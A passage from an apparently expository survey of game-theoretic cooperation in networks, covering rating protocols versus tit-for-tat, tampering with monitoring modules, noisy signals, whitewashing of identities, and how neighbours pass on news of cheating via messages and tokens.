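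An agent with more neighbours depends less on each one. Suppose every agent has d neighbours and receives 1/d from each. The required δ under tit-for-tat is then 1 − 1/(2d), which is 0.75 for two neighbours and 0.95 for ten. Under ratings, it is 0.5 for any d.

When agents are too impatient to sustain the optimum with tit-for-tat, they can still sustain smaller gifts. At δ = 0.5, each agent in the ring can give each neighbour up to 0.28, which leaves it with a payoff of 0.88 instead of 1. The difference is larger in the star with three leaves. Even with δ close to 1, tit-for-tat can reach a welfare of only about 3.23 if the leaves are all treated alike, compared with 3.86 under ratings. The centre loses little if one of its three leaves stops giving, so it will give each leaf only about 0.4.

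Xu and colleagues prove in general that ratings can sustain any amounts that tit-for-tat can. In their simulations of 100 agents, each with the same number of neighbours, the rating protocol did at least as well as tit-for-tat at every discount factor they tried. The rating protocol is also easier to optimise, because the amounts that satisfy δb_i ≥ c_i form a convex set, so the modules can search it with simple local steps. The amounts that tit-for-tat can sustain don't form a convex set, and finding the best of them is often intractable.

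This comparison covers only one simple form of direct reciprocation. It also assumes that the modules are free, whereas tit-for-tat needs none, because each agent can see what a neighbour gave it. Tit-for-tat would therefore be the sensible choice in a sparse network of patient agents, where both methods reach the optimum.

### When self-interest costs nothing

Xu and colleagues argue that self-interest causes no loss in networks where agents have few neighbours. Suppose that all agents have the same benefit function b, which depends only on the total they receive, and let d̄ be the number for which δb(d̄) = d̄. According to their proposition, the price of anarchy is 1 if nobody has more than d̄ neighbours.

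This proposition is too broad as stated. The proof assumes that obedient agents should share as much as possible whenever b(d) is at least d, meaning that the total benefit from d neighbours covers the total cost. But that is optimal only if the last unit shared is also worth its cost. The star with three leaves is a counterexample. When δ = 1, b(3) = 3, so the proposition covers agents with up to three neighbours, but the price of anarchy in that star is 28/27.

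The result holds once the missing requirement is added. If every agent should give each neighbour a full unit, each agent gives as much as it receives, and none is in the position of the star's centre. For example, if the measurement error has a variance of 16 instead of 4, receiving S units is worth 16S/(1 + S), and even the third unit is worth more than 1. Full sharing is then optimal in any network where no agent has more than three neighbours. An agent with three neighbours gives 3 units for a benefit of 12, so it complies at any δ of 0.25 or more. The loss disappears because information is valuable relative to what the giver gives up to provide it. Having few neighbours helps only because it keeps the last unit valuable.

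Some networks lose nothing even without full sharing. Xu and colleagues simulated stars of different sizes with a variance of 8 and discount factors (δ) of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The price of anarchy was 1 in small stars and rose with the number of leaves, and it was higher when agents were less patient. Under the approximate benefit formula, if agents were obedient, the centre would give each leaf a full unit, the most a link can carry, and receive 1.83 units in total, worth 5.17 to it. A self-interested centre agrees to this as long as there are no more than 5.17δ leaves. Losses should therefore begin above five leaves when δ = 1, four when δ is 0.9 or 0.8, and three when δ = 0.7.

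They also simulated scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many neighbours and most have few. With perfect monitoring, the price of anarchy was between 1.00 and 1.03. The losses were much smaller than in big stars, probably because most agents in these networks can get help from several neighbours and don't have to rely on a single overburdened hub.

### Later work on sharing over networks

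*Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents* (Xu, Song and Van der Schaar, 2014), the journal version of the paper, extends the framework from information to goods. In *Efficient Working and Shirking in Information Sharing Networks* (2015), Xu and Van der Schaar study who should produce the information. They find that the best rating scheme sometimes lets less productive agents produce nothing, because this gives the more productive ones the strongest incentive to work.

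In the running example, a neighbour's reading is worth the same in every period because the quantity that agents measure keeps changing. In *Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents*, Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed (2015) study agents who all estimate the same fixed quantities from a stream of data, so an agent gains less from a neighbour's estimate as its own improves. In each period, an agent is paired at random with at most one neighbour, and each of the two decides whether to send its current estimate at a cost to itself. No agent sends its estimate without an incentive.

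Yu and colleagues propose a protocol in which a reputation score summarises a neighbour's past actions. An agent uses the score to predict whether the neighbour will share, and weighs this against the current value and cost of sharing. When the cost of sending is high, total welfare is higher under the protocol than when obedient agents always share, because those agents keep sending information that has become almost worthless. Yu and colleagues analyse whether the estimation errors remain stable but not whether the strategies form an equilibrium, so their results don't guarantee that a fully rational agent would comply. Yu's (2017) dissertation adds a second approach, in which agents also choose with whom to form clusters and share information.

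*Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Vinh and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that agents are fully rational. Its agents are devices on a grid that jointly train a machine-learning model without a central server. Each device either shares its model's parameters with its four neighbours or free-rides. After each round, it picks a random neighbour and may copy that neighbour's strategy. Copying is more likely if the neighbour scored better. When the researchers added rewards for a good reputation and penalties for a bad one, the share of cooperating devices rose from below 5% to nearly 100%, and the models' average accuracy rose from about 70% to 82%.

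Unlike a rating protocol, these incentives reward a device for sharing even with a free-rider and penalise it for refusing one. They resemble a subsidy for sharing and a tax on refusing. If they are large enough, a device does better by cooperating whatever its neighbours do, so the simulation doesn't show that neighbours could achieve the same result merely by withholding help from one another.

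### Who guarantees the modules

Xu and colleagues' protocol has no central monitor, but it relies on a trusted monitoring module at every agent. They describe these modules as non-strategic, and a footnote gives tamper-proof software or hardware as an example. Each module must report its agent's conduct truthfully while the protocol runs and use its agent's true benefit function during the design phase. In practice, the agent would probably own the device containing the module and would have a strong incentive to interfere with it.

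Because the monitoring is spread out, there is no central computer whose failure would stop the whole system, and no single body learns everybody's preferences and conduct. At first, a faulty module that misreports conduct affects only its agent's neighbours. But each agent's device must be protected from tampering, whereas a central authority has only one system to protect.

An agent could gain a lot by tampering with the design phase alone. Take the star with three leaves and δ close to 1, and suppose the centre makes its module use half its true benefit. The modules then calculate that the centre won't agree to do nearly as much work. The resulting protocol requires the centre to give 0.35 to each leaf instead of 0.75, and each leaf to give 0.37. The centre's payoff rises from 0 to 1.05, each leaf's falls from 1.29 to 0.67, and total welfare falls from 3.86 to 3.05. Everybody complies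 with this protocol, so the ratings don't reveal the tampering.

Tanaka and colleagues show that dual decomposition can be manipulated in this way even when agents pay for what they receive. In their example, two players divide one unit of a resource. A player that receives z bears a cost of (1 − z)² and also pays the market price for z. If both follow the algorithm, each gets half a unit at a price of 1 and has a total cost of 0.75. If one player asks for a third of a unit in every round, the price falls to 2/3 and that player's total cost falls to 0.67.

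Their remedy is a tax that makes each agent bear the costs its behaviour imposes on the others. They prove that if agents' possible cost functions are varied enough, every efficient algorithm that agents have no incentive to manipulate must use a tax of this type. The agents can sometimes do the main computation with their neighbours alone, but a leader, acting as a central authority, still has to announce the algorithm at the start and calculate the taxes at the end, over secure links. Agents must also be unable to avoid the tax by quitting.

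*Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2017) shows that agents can calculate such taxes from their neighbours' messages alone. To divide a fixed supply of a good, each agent sends its neighbours its own demand and its estimates of everybody else's. Its tax includes a penalty if its estimates don't match what its neighbours sent, so it has a reason to pass on information accurately. The price it pays per unit depends only on its neighbours' messages, so it can't lower that price by changing its own. The game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which the allocation is efficient and the taxes sum to zero. Agents who don't know one another's preferences can reach it by repeatedly adjusting their messages. *Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) designs similar mechanisms for sharing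 the capacity of communication networks.

*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) uses payments in machine learning, where an agent may exaggerate its contributions to pull a jointly trained model in its own favour. The payments depend on differences between model parameters, which are much easier to compute than the harm an agent does to everyone else. They keep an agent's gain from manipulation small, and the training still converges accurately. The method isn't meant to stop malicious agents who want to disrupt the system even at a loss to themselves.

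These mechanisms give agents a reason to be honest about their preferences, but they require money or something like it, and somebody has to enforce payment, so none of them makes the modules unnecessary. Ratings were attractive because neighbours could punish a cheat just by withholding help.

Honest reports about conduct are just as important. An agent that could make its module report compliance every time would give nothing and keep the top rating forever. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) gives a condition that shows how much depends on the monitor. Qazi studies networks in which independent providers supply services such as data storage or wireless coverage. Each provider deposits collateral and faces an audit every period. A provider that fails loses part of its collateral and drops to the lowest tier of a reputation ladder,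 where rewards are smaller. It must then pass several audits in a row to return to good standing.

For each way of cheating, Qazi divides the provider's gain by the increase in its probability of failing the audit. If cheating saves 1 and raises the probability of failing from 5% to 55%, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. As long as every profitable way of cheating raises the probability of failing, and no costlier action lowers it, providers comply exactly when

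lost collateral + δ × (the future payoff lost with the reputation) ≥ the highest such ratio.

The theorem of Xu and colleagues fits this formula. Their agents have no collateral, a perfect monitor catches every deviation, and an agent with a bad rating loses b_i, so the condition becomes δb_i ≥ c_i. Qazi proves that no pass/fail scheme can deter an agent that can cheat without raising its probability of failing, however large the collateral. An agent that controls its own module can cheat in this way.

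Qazi's framework also relies on trust. It assumes that the auditors report truthfully and that the protocol applies its penalties automatically, as a program on a blockchain can. Truthful reports have been difficult to get on two existing networks. Filecoin takes collateral from storage providers who fail to prove that they are storing data, and Helium has wireless hotspots confirm one another's coverage. According to Qazi, both have suffered substantial attacks by providers who faked their locations or bought their own services to collect rewards.

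## Errors, forgiveness and new members

Even an honest module can record its agent's behavior incorrectly, because a message may get lost or the module may miss a shortfall. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the signal about an agent is wrong with probability ε in each period. The designer must then decide how often an agent should lose its good rating after a bad signal, and how soon the agent can regain it.

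### The mildest punishment that still deters

In the ring of four agents, each agent receives a benefit of b = 2 per period and gives c = 1. Let δ be 0.9. If monitoring is perfect, permanent punishment deters best. An agent that loses its good rating forever gives up a payoff of 1 in every later period, worth 9 today, while an agent that loses it for one period gives up a benefit of 2, worth 1.8 today. Both losses exceed the 1 that an agent saves by withholding.

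With errors, permanent punishment eventually destroys the network, as it does under central ratings and contagion. If ε = 0.1, the first false signal in the ring comes after about three periods on average.

Xu and colleagues therefore look for the update probabilities that keep agents in good standing for as much of the time as possible. They keep the two-rating protocol, in which α is the probability that a bad signal costs an agent its good rating, and β the probability that a good signal restores it. An agent that always complies loses a good rating with probability εα per period and regains one with probability (1 − ε)β. In the long run, the share of time it has a good rating is

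(1 − ε)β / [εα + (1 − ε)β].

The designer wants a low α and a high β, but agents must still have a reason to comply. According to the paper, this requires α ≥ [1 − δ(1 − β)]c/(δb). The best choice is then

β = 1 and α = c/(δb).

A badly rated agent always regains its good rating after one period of recorded compliance. A well-rated agent that receives a bad signal loses its good rating with probability α, the lowest probability that deters noncompliance. In the ring, α is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and agents have good ratings 94% of the time, compared with 90% if every bad signal led to a demotion. Each module can calculate α from its own agent's benefit and cost.

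Slower recovery would make each demotion a harsher punishment, so demotions could be rarer, but average welfare would fall. The slowest recovery that the paper's constraints allow in the ring is β = 0.11. The required α then also falls to 0.11, and agents have good ratings only 90% of the time. Agents discount the later periods of a long punishment, so those periods deter little, but the sharing lost in them counts fully towards average welfare.

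Zhang and colleagues found a similar balance in their central protocol when they let a bad report lower a rating by fewer levels. With four ratings, the best punishment increased from a drop of one level to two and then three as the cost of serving rose.

### Putting the error rate into the constraint

Xu and colleagues use ε to calculate how often agents have good ratings but omit it from the payoffs and incentive constraints, even though errors weaken incentives here as they do in the central protocol. The paper doesn't give the corrected condition, but it can be derived from the update rule.

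With a good rating, an agent that complies drops with probability εα, and one that withholds drops with probability (1 − ε)α. Withholding therefore raises the risk by (1 − 2ε)α. Let D be the difference between the long-run payoffs of a good and a bad rating. The agent complies if

δ(1 − 2ε)αD ≥ c.

When recovery is certain after a good signal, a compliant agent with a good rating keeps it with probability 1 − εα, and a compliant agent with a bad rating regains a good one with probability 1 − ε. The gap between these probabilities is ε(1 − α), so D = b + δε(1 − α)D, which gives D = b/[1 − δε(1 − α)]. Substituting this into the constraint gives the lowest demotion probability that works:

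α = c(1 − δε) / (δ[(1 − 2ε)b − εc]).

This is at most 1 exactly when

δ(1 − 2ε)b ≥ c.

The corrected condition for a network has the same form as the one Zhang and colleagues derived for a central record-keeper and random partners. Making recovery certain is still the best choice.

In the ring with δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the demotion probability rises from 0.56 to 0.67. At 0.56, an agent would withhold, because doing so would save it 1 and lose it only 0.83 in expected future payoffs. At 0.67, agents comply and have good ratings 93% of the time. If more than 22% of signals are wrong, no two-rating protocol of this kind can sustain these amounts.

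The correction matters most for overburdened agents. In the star with three leaves and δ = 0.9, the algorithm left the centre exactly indifferent between giving and withholding. Any error rate above zero makes withholding better for the centre, even if every bad signal leads to a demotion, and the leaves lose their only source of help. The modules can prevent this by using δ(1 − 2ε) instead of δ to compute the amounts. With ε = 0.1, the centre then gives each leaf 0.56 instead of 0.69, and welfare while all ratings are good is 3.56 instead of 3.78.

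In the scale-free networks that Xu and colleagues simulated, errors raised the price of anarchy only slightly, from 1.00–1.03 to 1.01–1.04 when 5% of signals were wrong and to 1.02–1.05 when 10% were. The simulations used the uncorrected rule, so they probably understate these losses somewhat. They also assume compliance, although hubs whose constraints were already tight might have stopped sharing.

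### Rules that take account of past punishments

Greater patience hardly reduces the loss from errors under the two-rating protocol. In the ring with 10% errors, agents have bad ratings 7% of the time at δ = 0.9 and just over 6% as δ approaches 1. Xiao and van der Schaar found a larger loss in a simulated platform with five randomly matched users, where b = 3, c = 1 and 10% of reports were wrong. They searched rules for choosing among three plans based on how many users have each rating. The best rule reached 69% of the optimum at δ = 0.7 and never more than 72%, however patient the users were.

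Their solution is to let the recommendation depend on the history of these rating distributions as well. The platform picks one of the same three plans each period:

- **Altruistic:** everybody serves.
- **Fair:** users serve only clients whose rating is at least as high as their own.
- **Selfish:** nobody serves.

The platform tracks only two numbers, the average future payoffs due to users with high and low ratings, so it doesn't need to store the whole history. If these are high enough, it recommends the altruistic plan. Otherwise it recommends the fair plan or, if all users have the same rating, the selfish plan. It then updates both numbers by solving two linear equations.

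In a simulation with ten users, six had low ratings in period 3, and the platform recommended the fair plan. In period 5, seven had low ratings, but the platform recommended the altruistic plan because it had recently punished. A rule based only on current ratings would have punished both times.

At any fixed error rate below 50%, users' payoff approaches what they would get from always serving everybody as δ approaches 1. A user gains c only once by shirking, while a difference in average payoff between the two ratings lasts for many periods. The more patient users are, the smaller the difference needed to deter them, and the less often the platform has to punish anyone.

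This result depends on the fair plan. Xiao and van der Schaar prove that a platform using only the altruistic and selfish plans can't approach the optimum, even if its users are extremely patient. With four high-rated and six low-rated users, the fair plan gives each high-rated user 2.67 and each low-rated user 0.67, compared with 2 each under the altruistic plan. Total payoffs fall from 20 to 14.7, whereas the selfish plan would reduce them to zero.

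The design relies on random matching and needs somebody to count ratings across the whole population and announce one plan to everyone. Neighbours on a fixed network have no such coordinator and are not matched at random. The result shows that errors need not cause a permanent loss, but it does not show that a distributed protocol can avoid one.

### Communities and fixed pairs under heavy noise

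Many results on community enforcement assume that errors are absent or very rare. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a large population in which cooperation often fails through bad luck. Randomly matched partners play the same scaled prisoner's dilemma as before, in which each earns 1 from mutual cooperation and g more from defecting on a cooperator. Their joint project succeeds with probability p if both cooperate and always fails otherwise. Later partners see an agent's past successes and failures, but not who caused the failures.

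The best strategy among coordination-proof equilibria is a tolerant form of contagion. Everyone starts as a cooperator. After a failure, a random draw that future partners can see turns an agent into a lifelong defector with some small probability. Cooperators cooperate with each other and defect against defectors. If agents live long enough, the highest possible share of cooperators is

m = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p],

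and average welfare is m², as long as p ≥ 4g/(1 + g)². Otherwise nobody cooperates. A fixed pair of sufficiently patient agents using a tolerant grim trigger gets 1 − g(1 − p)/p instead, or zero if this is negative. The formulas give the following results:

| Gain from defecting (g) | Chance of success (p) | Welfare in the community | Welfare in a fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
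| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.93 |

Noise does more damage in the community because it also affects agents who had no bad luck of their own. A cooperator who meets a defector also gets a failure on its record, and may become a defector. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best suited to relationships with low stakes, if the temptation to defect grows faster than the stakes, as economists commonly assume.

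Much of the damage disappears if agents can avoid a partner without it counting as a failure. Welfare in the second row then rises from 0.69 to 0.89. The neighbours' rating protocol has a similar safeguard for justified withholding. Fudenberg and Wolitzky leave networks to future work.

They expect that agents could do about as well by counting failures as by using random draws. The limit on the count must meet two requirements, which *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) describes for collusion in peer review. Two researchers secretly agree to bid to review each other's papers. Neither can see the other's bid, and a partner who bids gets the paper only with probability ρ. Each could end the arrangement after k rounds in a row without an assignment.

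To deter cheating, the limit k must be low enough that δᵏ ≥ δ*, where δ* is the minimum patience that cooperation requires. To keep the chance of wrongly ending an honest partnership at or below, say, 5% per round, k must be high enough that (1 − ρ)ᵏ ≤ 0.05. With δ = 0.95, δ* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, only k = 9 works. If ρ is 0.2, k would have to be at least 14 to meet the 5% target and at most 9 to deter cheating, so no limit works.

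### When new agents join

A newcomer to a network has links but no recommended amounts. Until the modules recompute the protocol, it and its neighbours have no reason to share with each other. Xu and colleagues let the modules recompute all the amounts and reset all the ratings with probability ρ in each period.

If the modules refresh rarely, newcomers stay outside for a long time. Suppose newcomers add an average of v per period to the welfare that obedient agents could reach. The average loss between two refreshes is then (1 − ρ)v/(2ρ), which is 12v at ρ = 0.04 but about 100v at ρ = 0.005.

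Refreshing too often weakens incentives. An agent that withholds just before a refresh gets a clean rating and escapes punishment, so it cares about its rating only if no refresh comes first. The condition for compliance becomes

(1 − ρ)δb ≥ c.

According to the paper's proof, frequent refreshing lowers the welfare that the protocol can sustain or leaves it unchanged. The proposition is wrongly worded as if frequent refreshing raised it.

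In the simulation, a network began with 50 agents, and a new one joined with probability 0.1 in each period. Any two agents had a 20% chance of being linked, and δ was 0.4. The price of anarchy was 1.35 at a refresh rate of 0.005, fell to 1.18 at 0.04 and rose to 1.41 at 0.14. The best rate, about 0.04, means one refresh every 25 periods, during which two or three agents join.

This figure depends heavily on how impatient the agents are. With perfect monitoring and δ = 0.9, agents in the ring would comply at any refresh rate up to 0.44. Refreshing weakens incentives because it resets the ratings, not because it recomputes the amounts, so modules that carried old ratings over into the new protocol could probably refresh much more often. Xu and colleagues don't consider this option.

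### Returning under a new name

Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad rating and returning under a new name. On many online services this takes little effort, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that software agents could automate it. If a new identity is easy enough to get, the threat of losing a reputation may no longer keep an agent honest.

An agent can manipulate its own record by whitewashing, and *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025) points out that such manipulation adds incentive constraints. Zhang and colleagues' constraint for whitewashing is that a newcomer's long-run payoff can exceed any existing member's by at most the cost of a new name.

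In the gift-giving game with b = 10, suppose servers refuse clients with rating 0, and newcomers start with rating 1. A member with rating 0 gains 10 by whitewashing, or rejoining under a new name, so it does this whenever a new name costs less than 10. If newcomers start with rating 0, whitewashing gains nothing, but servers also refuse innocent newcomers. With the earlier error and turnover rates, the share of fulfilled requests falls from 82% to 72%. In simulations with four ratings and a fixed whitewashing cost, starting newcomers at the top rating was best only when the cost of serving was low. At higher serving costs, cooperation was worth most when newcomers started at the bottom.

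Xiao and van der Schaar argue that their history-dependent mechanism resists whitewashing because high- and low-rated users get nearly the same average payoff per period. But over a patient user's whole future, the difference must still be worth more than c, or it wouldn't deter shirking. So a free new name with a high rating would defeat this mechanism too.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that putting newcomers at a disadvantage is close to the best possible defence against players who change names to escape a bad record. Their players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the two-agent sharing game. Each period, newcomers replace a fixed fraction *a* of the players. Everybody can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

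If names were permanent, players could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous period, and nearly everyone would cooperate. But if players could change names freely, a cheater would return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes defect against them, depending on a random signal that everyone sees.

If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players need to defect against newcomers in about 58% of periods. A newcomer then expects to lose about 1.05 in its first period. That is just enough to deter cheating, which gains 1 but, if the cheat is still around in the next period, forces it to pay the dues again. Players recover about half of their dues later, when they collect from other newcomers. The rest is a net loss, and the average payoff per period is

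1 − a/(2 − a),

or about 0.95 instead of 1.

When the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than one in which established players take from newcomers. Players will keep their names only if established players can expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers. Taking from newcomers creates this gap with the smallest total loss, because part of what newcomers lose goes to the established players. If newcomers instead played for low stakes with one another until they had built a reputation, nobody would gain what they lost.

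Charging dues only after a period in which somebody cheated would spare most newcomers, but in a large population somebody errs almost every period. If each member errs in 1% of periods, a group of 1,000 has practically no error-free periods, while a group of 20 is error-free in 82% of them. The theorem therefore does not rule out gentler treatment of newcomers in small neighbourhoods.

The neighbours' rating protocol could give newcomers a bad rating as soon as they receive recommended amounts. A newcomer would then serve its neighbours for one period without receiving anything, exactly like an agent that had just lost its good rating, so an agent would gain nothing by returning under a new name.

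An entry fee for each name can replace dues, and no cooperation is lost if the money goes to other players. But a single fee may not work for everyone. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten periods on average, and a unit of money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. Deterring rich players from defecting takes a fee of at least 111, but poor players wouldn't join at that price because they gain at most 10 from a lifetime of cooperation.

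Another proposal is to give people names they can't replace. An intermediary checks each person's true identity and certifies only one name per person for each community. To protect privacy, it signs the name in encrypted form, so it never learns which name belongs to whom. Players cooperate with certified newcomers and defect against anyone without a certificate, which restores nearly full cooperation without dues. But the community again depends on a central body, this time to prevent anyone from getting a second name.

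## Passing information about behaviour across the network, and protecting it from lies

A planner could tell every agent who cheated whom. Without a planner, agents can tell their neighbours what they have seen, and the neighbours can pass it on. How well this works depends on the shape of the network and on whether the agents along the way have a reason to tell the truth.

### Agents who can block the news

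In an example network of five agents, A, B and C form one triangle, C, D and E form another, and the triangles meet only at C. If C cheats A, A can warn B directly, but a warning can reach D and E only through C, which has a strong incentive not to pass it on. C could also tell D and E that A had cheated, and they would have no way to check.

If B and D are also linked, A's warning can travel through B to D and on to E, and C can no longer stop it. The network becomes 2-connected, meaning it stays connected when any single agent leaves. Any two agents in such a network lie on a common cycle, so news can travel between them in either direction around that cycle.

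Wolitzky (2015), in *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks*, uses three agents in a line to show how an agent's position can let it cheat one neighbour without the other finding out. In the earlier example, an agent gains 1.4 by cheating one neighbour and 0.5 by cheating the other, and loses 1 (at δ = 0.5) for each link on which cooperation ends. It cooperates with both only if both would punish any cheating. If this agent is in the middle of the line, with the stronger temptation on its left, the right agent can learn about the left link only from the middle agent. The middle agent can therefore cheat on the left and behave as before on the right, and no exchange of messages can prevent this.

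Wolitzky proves that messages between neighbours can replace public information in every game only if the network is 2-connected. If it is, agents can reach any equilibrium payoff they could reach if they saw everything, at the same discount factor. After each period, they report everything they have seen and heard, over several rounds. If somebody lies, a contradictory report eventually arrives by a route that avoids the liar. Whoever receives it alerts the others, and everybody switches to permanent punishment. This threat deters lying but, as with contagion, the punishment would also hurt innocent agents.

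A network that fails this test can still sustain cooperation if the victim's own threat of punishment is strong enough to deter defection when news of it is blocked. In the line, for example, a middle agent with δ of at least 0.58 would cooperate with the left agent even if only the left agent punished it.

The test also matters for the neighbours' rating protocol if an agent can tamper with its own module. An agent it cheats must then warn the cheater's other neighbours by a route that avoids the cheater. Such a route always exists in a ring, but every route between the leaves of a star passes through the centre, so the centre could cheat one leaf without the others hearing of it.

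### Finding out who deviated

In Benso's model, agents use messages to identify the deviator, so that they can punish only that agent and later return to cooperation. An agent's payoff may depend on everyone's actions, but the agent sees only its neighbours' actions and can send messages only to them. Benso proves that a folk theorem holds exactly when the network is 2-connected. Renault and Tomala had already shown in 1998 that on any other network the folk theorem fails for some payoffs. Marie Laclau had proved for four agents that 2-connectedness is sufficient when agents must have a reason to carry out their threats, and Benso extends this result to any number of agents.

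The equilibrium has four phases:

1. **Cooperation.** Agents play the agreed actions. In every period, each also sends its neighbours an empty message with a random number between 0 and 1, called an authentication key.
2. **Communication.** If somebody deviates, its neighbours repeatedly announce its name and the period in which it deviated, with a new key each time. Agents who come to believe the news announce it too. Meanwhile, everybody keeps playing the agreed actions.
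3. **Punishment.** After a fixed number of periods, everybody knows the name. They all start at the same moment to hold the deviator to its minimax payoff, for a limited time.
4. **Reward.** Agents first report what their neighbours did during the punishment. Those who carried it out then receive a bonus in later periods, and the deviator does not.

The keys protect the second phase from liars. Suppose that in a ring of five agents, A to E, B falsely announces that A has deviated. C, B's other neighbour, can't see A and will believe B only if B repeats the announcement in four periods out of a block of seven, and no valid alarm has arrived by the fourth.

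A also hears the announcement, knows it is false, and sends an alarm the other way round the ring. The alarm names B as a liar and quotes the key that B attached to the announcement. E passes the alarm to D, and D passes it to C, which receives it by the fourth repetition. C sees that the key matches the one it got from B and rejects the announcement.

An agent that never heard B's message can't fake such an alarm, because its chance of guessing the key is zero. A heard the message, so A could use the key to discredit a true announcement by B. But true news travels round the ring in both directions, and by Benso's count, stopping it on both sides of this ring takes at least eight lies in a block of seven periods. So if at most one agent lies per period, at least one more agent learns the truth in each block. Lies never change what the others do next, so nobody needs to punish lying.

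This security takes a lot of time. If the longest cycle in the network has n′ agents, the communication phase lasts

L = 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3) periods.

That is 15 periods in a ring of five, 120 in a ring of ten and 19,110 in a ring of a hundred. With δ = 0.99, a punishment 15 periods away keeps 86% of its weight, one 120 periods away keeps 30%, and one 19,110 periods away keeps practically none. Contagion would cross the ring of a hundred in 50 periods. The theorem covers large networks only because agents in it can be as patient as necessary.

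It also needs other strong assumptions. Agents observe their neighbours without error, messages are free and never get lost, and everybody knows the whole network. At most one agent deviates in any period, and at most one lies. Benso conjectures that protection against k simultaneous deviators would need a 2k-connected network, and leaves coalitions of deviators as an open problem.

The protocol also relies on a lie reaching the liar's neighbours on both sides with the same key. But the model also lets agents write to a single neighbour, so B could lie only to C and A would never hear it. Agents should presumably ignore any report that the sender didn't address to all its neighbours.

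### What a token can do that a message can't

Agents on a network that isn't 2-connected can use tokens, which are harder to fake than words. The tokens are identical and have no intrinsic value, and agents can pass them freely to their neighbours. Wolitzky's main result is that tokens, together with messages, replicate public information on every connected network.

In the line of three, the left and right agents start with a supply of tokens and the middle agent has none. After a period in which everybody has cooperated, the left agent sends one token to the middle agent, which passes it on to the right agent. The right agent adds one of its own and sends both back through the middle. The left agent then sends a larger number of tokens to the right agent, which returns them to confirm that all is well.

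Suppose the middle agent cheats the left agent. The left agent stops sending tokens, and the middle agent has none of its own to pass to the right agent. The right agent notices that no tokens have arrived and stops cooperating too. The middle agent now gains 1.4 and loses 2 by cheating the left agent, so it cooperates on both links.

An agent can easily make up a message, but it can't pass on a token it doesn't have. It can only hold tokens back, and the scheme treats a shortfall as bad news. To report other events, agents give each possible outcome a number and send that many tokens. The agents at both ends add the number they believe to be right, so if the middle agent has reported different outcomes to them, the total is too small whichever number is larger.

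Everybody must know how many tokens each agent had at the start, and Wolitzky shows that the result can fail otherwise. The tokens must also be infinitely divisible, because the amounts shrink every period to keep the end agents from running out. Handing out new tokens every period would avoid this, but it would require a planner. A token lost by accident also looks exactly like cheating, so it ends cooperation for good.

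### When agents notice harm but not who caused it

In the models so far, agents could see what each neighbour does. *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) studies agents who see only their own payoffs. When a neighbour deviates, an agent notices because its payoff changes, but it may not know which neighbour deviated. However, agents can send messages to everybody, including public announcements.

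A folk theorem then holds exactly when no two agents have the same neighbours, not counting each other. If two agents do have the same neighbours, a deviation by either would harm the same agents, so no witness can clear either of them. For some payoffs, their neighbours also can't punish both at once, because punishing one rewards the other.

Four agents in a line, numbered 1 to 4, pass the test. Suppose agent 2 deviates. Agent 1 knows who did it, because it has only one neighbour. Agent 3 suspects both 2 and 4. Everybody now publicly lists the agents it considers innocent:

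| Agent | What it knows | Whom it lists as innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its only neighbour deviated | 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | It deviated, and confesses | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | Either 2 or 4 deviated | 1, 3 |
| 4 | Its only neighbour did nothing wrong | 3, 4 |

Any agent who appears on at least two lists is cleared, which leaves only agent 2. If one of the four lies, agents 1, 3 and 4 still appear on at least two lists, and agent 2 appears on at most one. The confession provides a second source if a witness lies. The deviator can't escape by denying what it did when the others report truthfully, so it loses nothing by confessing.

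An agent at the end of the line has only one witness. If agent 2 accuses agent 1 and agent 1 denies it, agents 3 and 4 can't tell which of them is lying. Laclau's solution is to punish both, which is possible because no agent is a neighbour of both.

More links always help news spread, but here they can make it harder to identify the culprit. A ring of four is 2-connected, but it fails because agents on opposite sides have the same neighbours. A complete network also fails, as does any star, because its leaves all have the same single neighbour. In the cooperative estimation game, the centre's benefit depends only on the total it receives, so it couldn't tell from its payoff which leaf gave too little. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the modules observe each transfer.

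### Why a victim may keep quiet

Laclau and Benso make sure that a lie by one agent has no effect. If a single report does matter, the victim must want to report the cheating. Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that victims often don't want to report it.

In a new version of the Ann, Bob and Carol example, partners talk before they choose how much to put at stake. They can hide past events but can't invent any. As before, Bob's threat alone can keep Ann cooperating at stakes of up to 10. If Bob always told Carol what Ann had done, and both then shunned Ann forever, Ann would cooperate at stakes of up to 13.2, the same as under contagion.

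Suppose the stakes are 13.2, Ann cheats Bob, and Bob then meets Carol. If he tells her, they both lose Ann as a partner for good, and only their threats to each other keep them honest. They lower their stakes to 10, and Bob's payoff is 10 today plus an expected 100 later. If he says nothing, Carol still offers stakes of 13.2, and he can cheat her and collect 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. So Bob hides what Ann did and cheats Carol.

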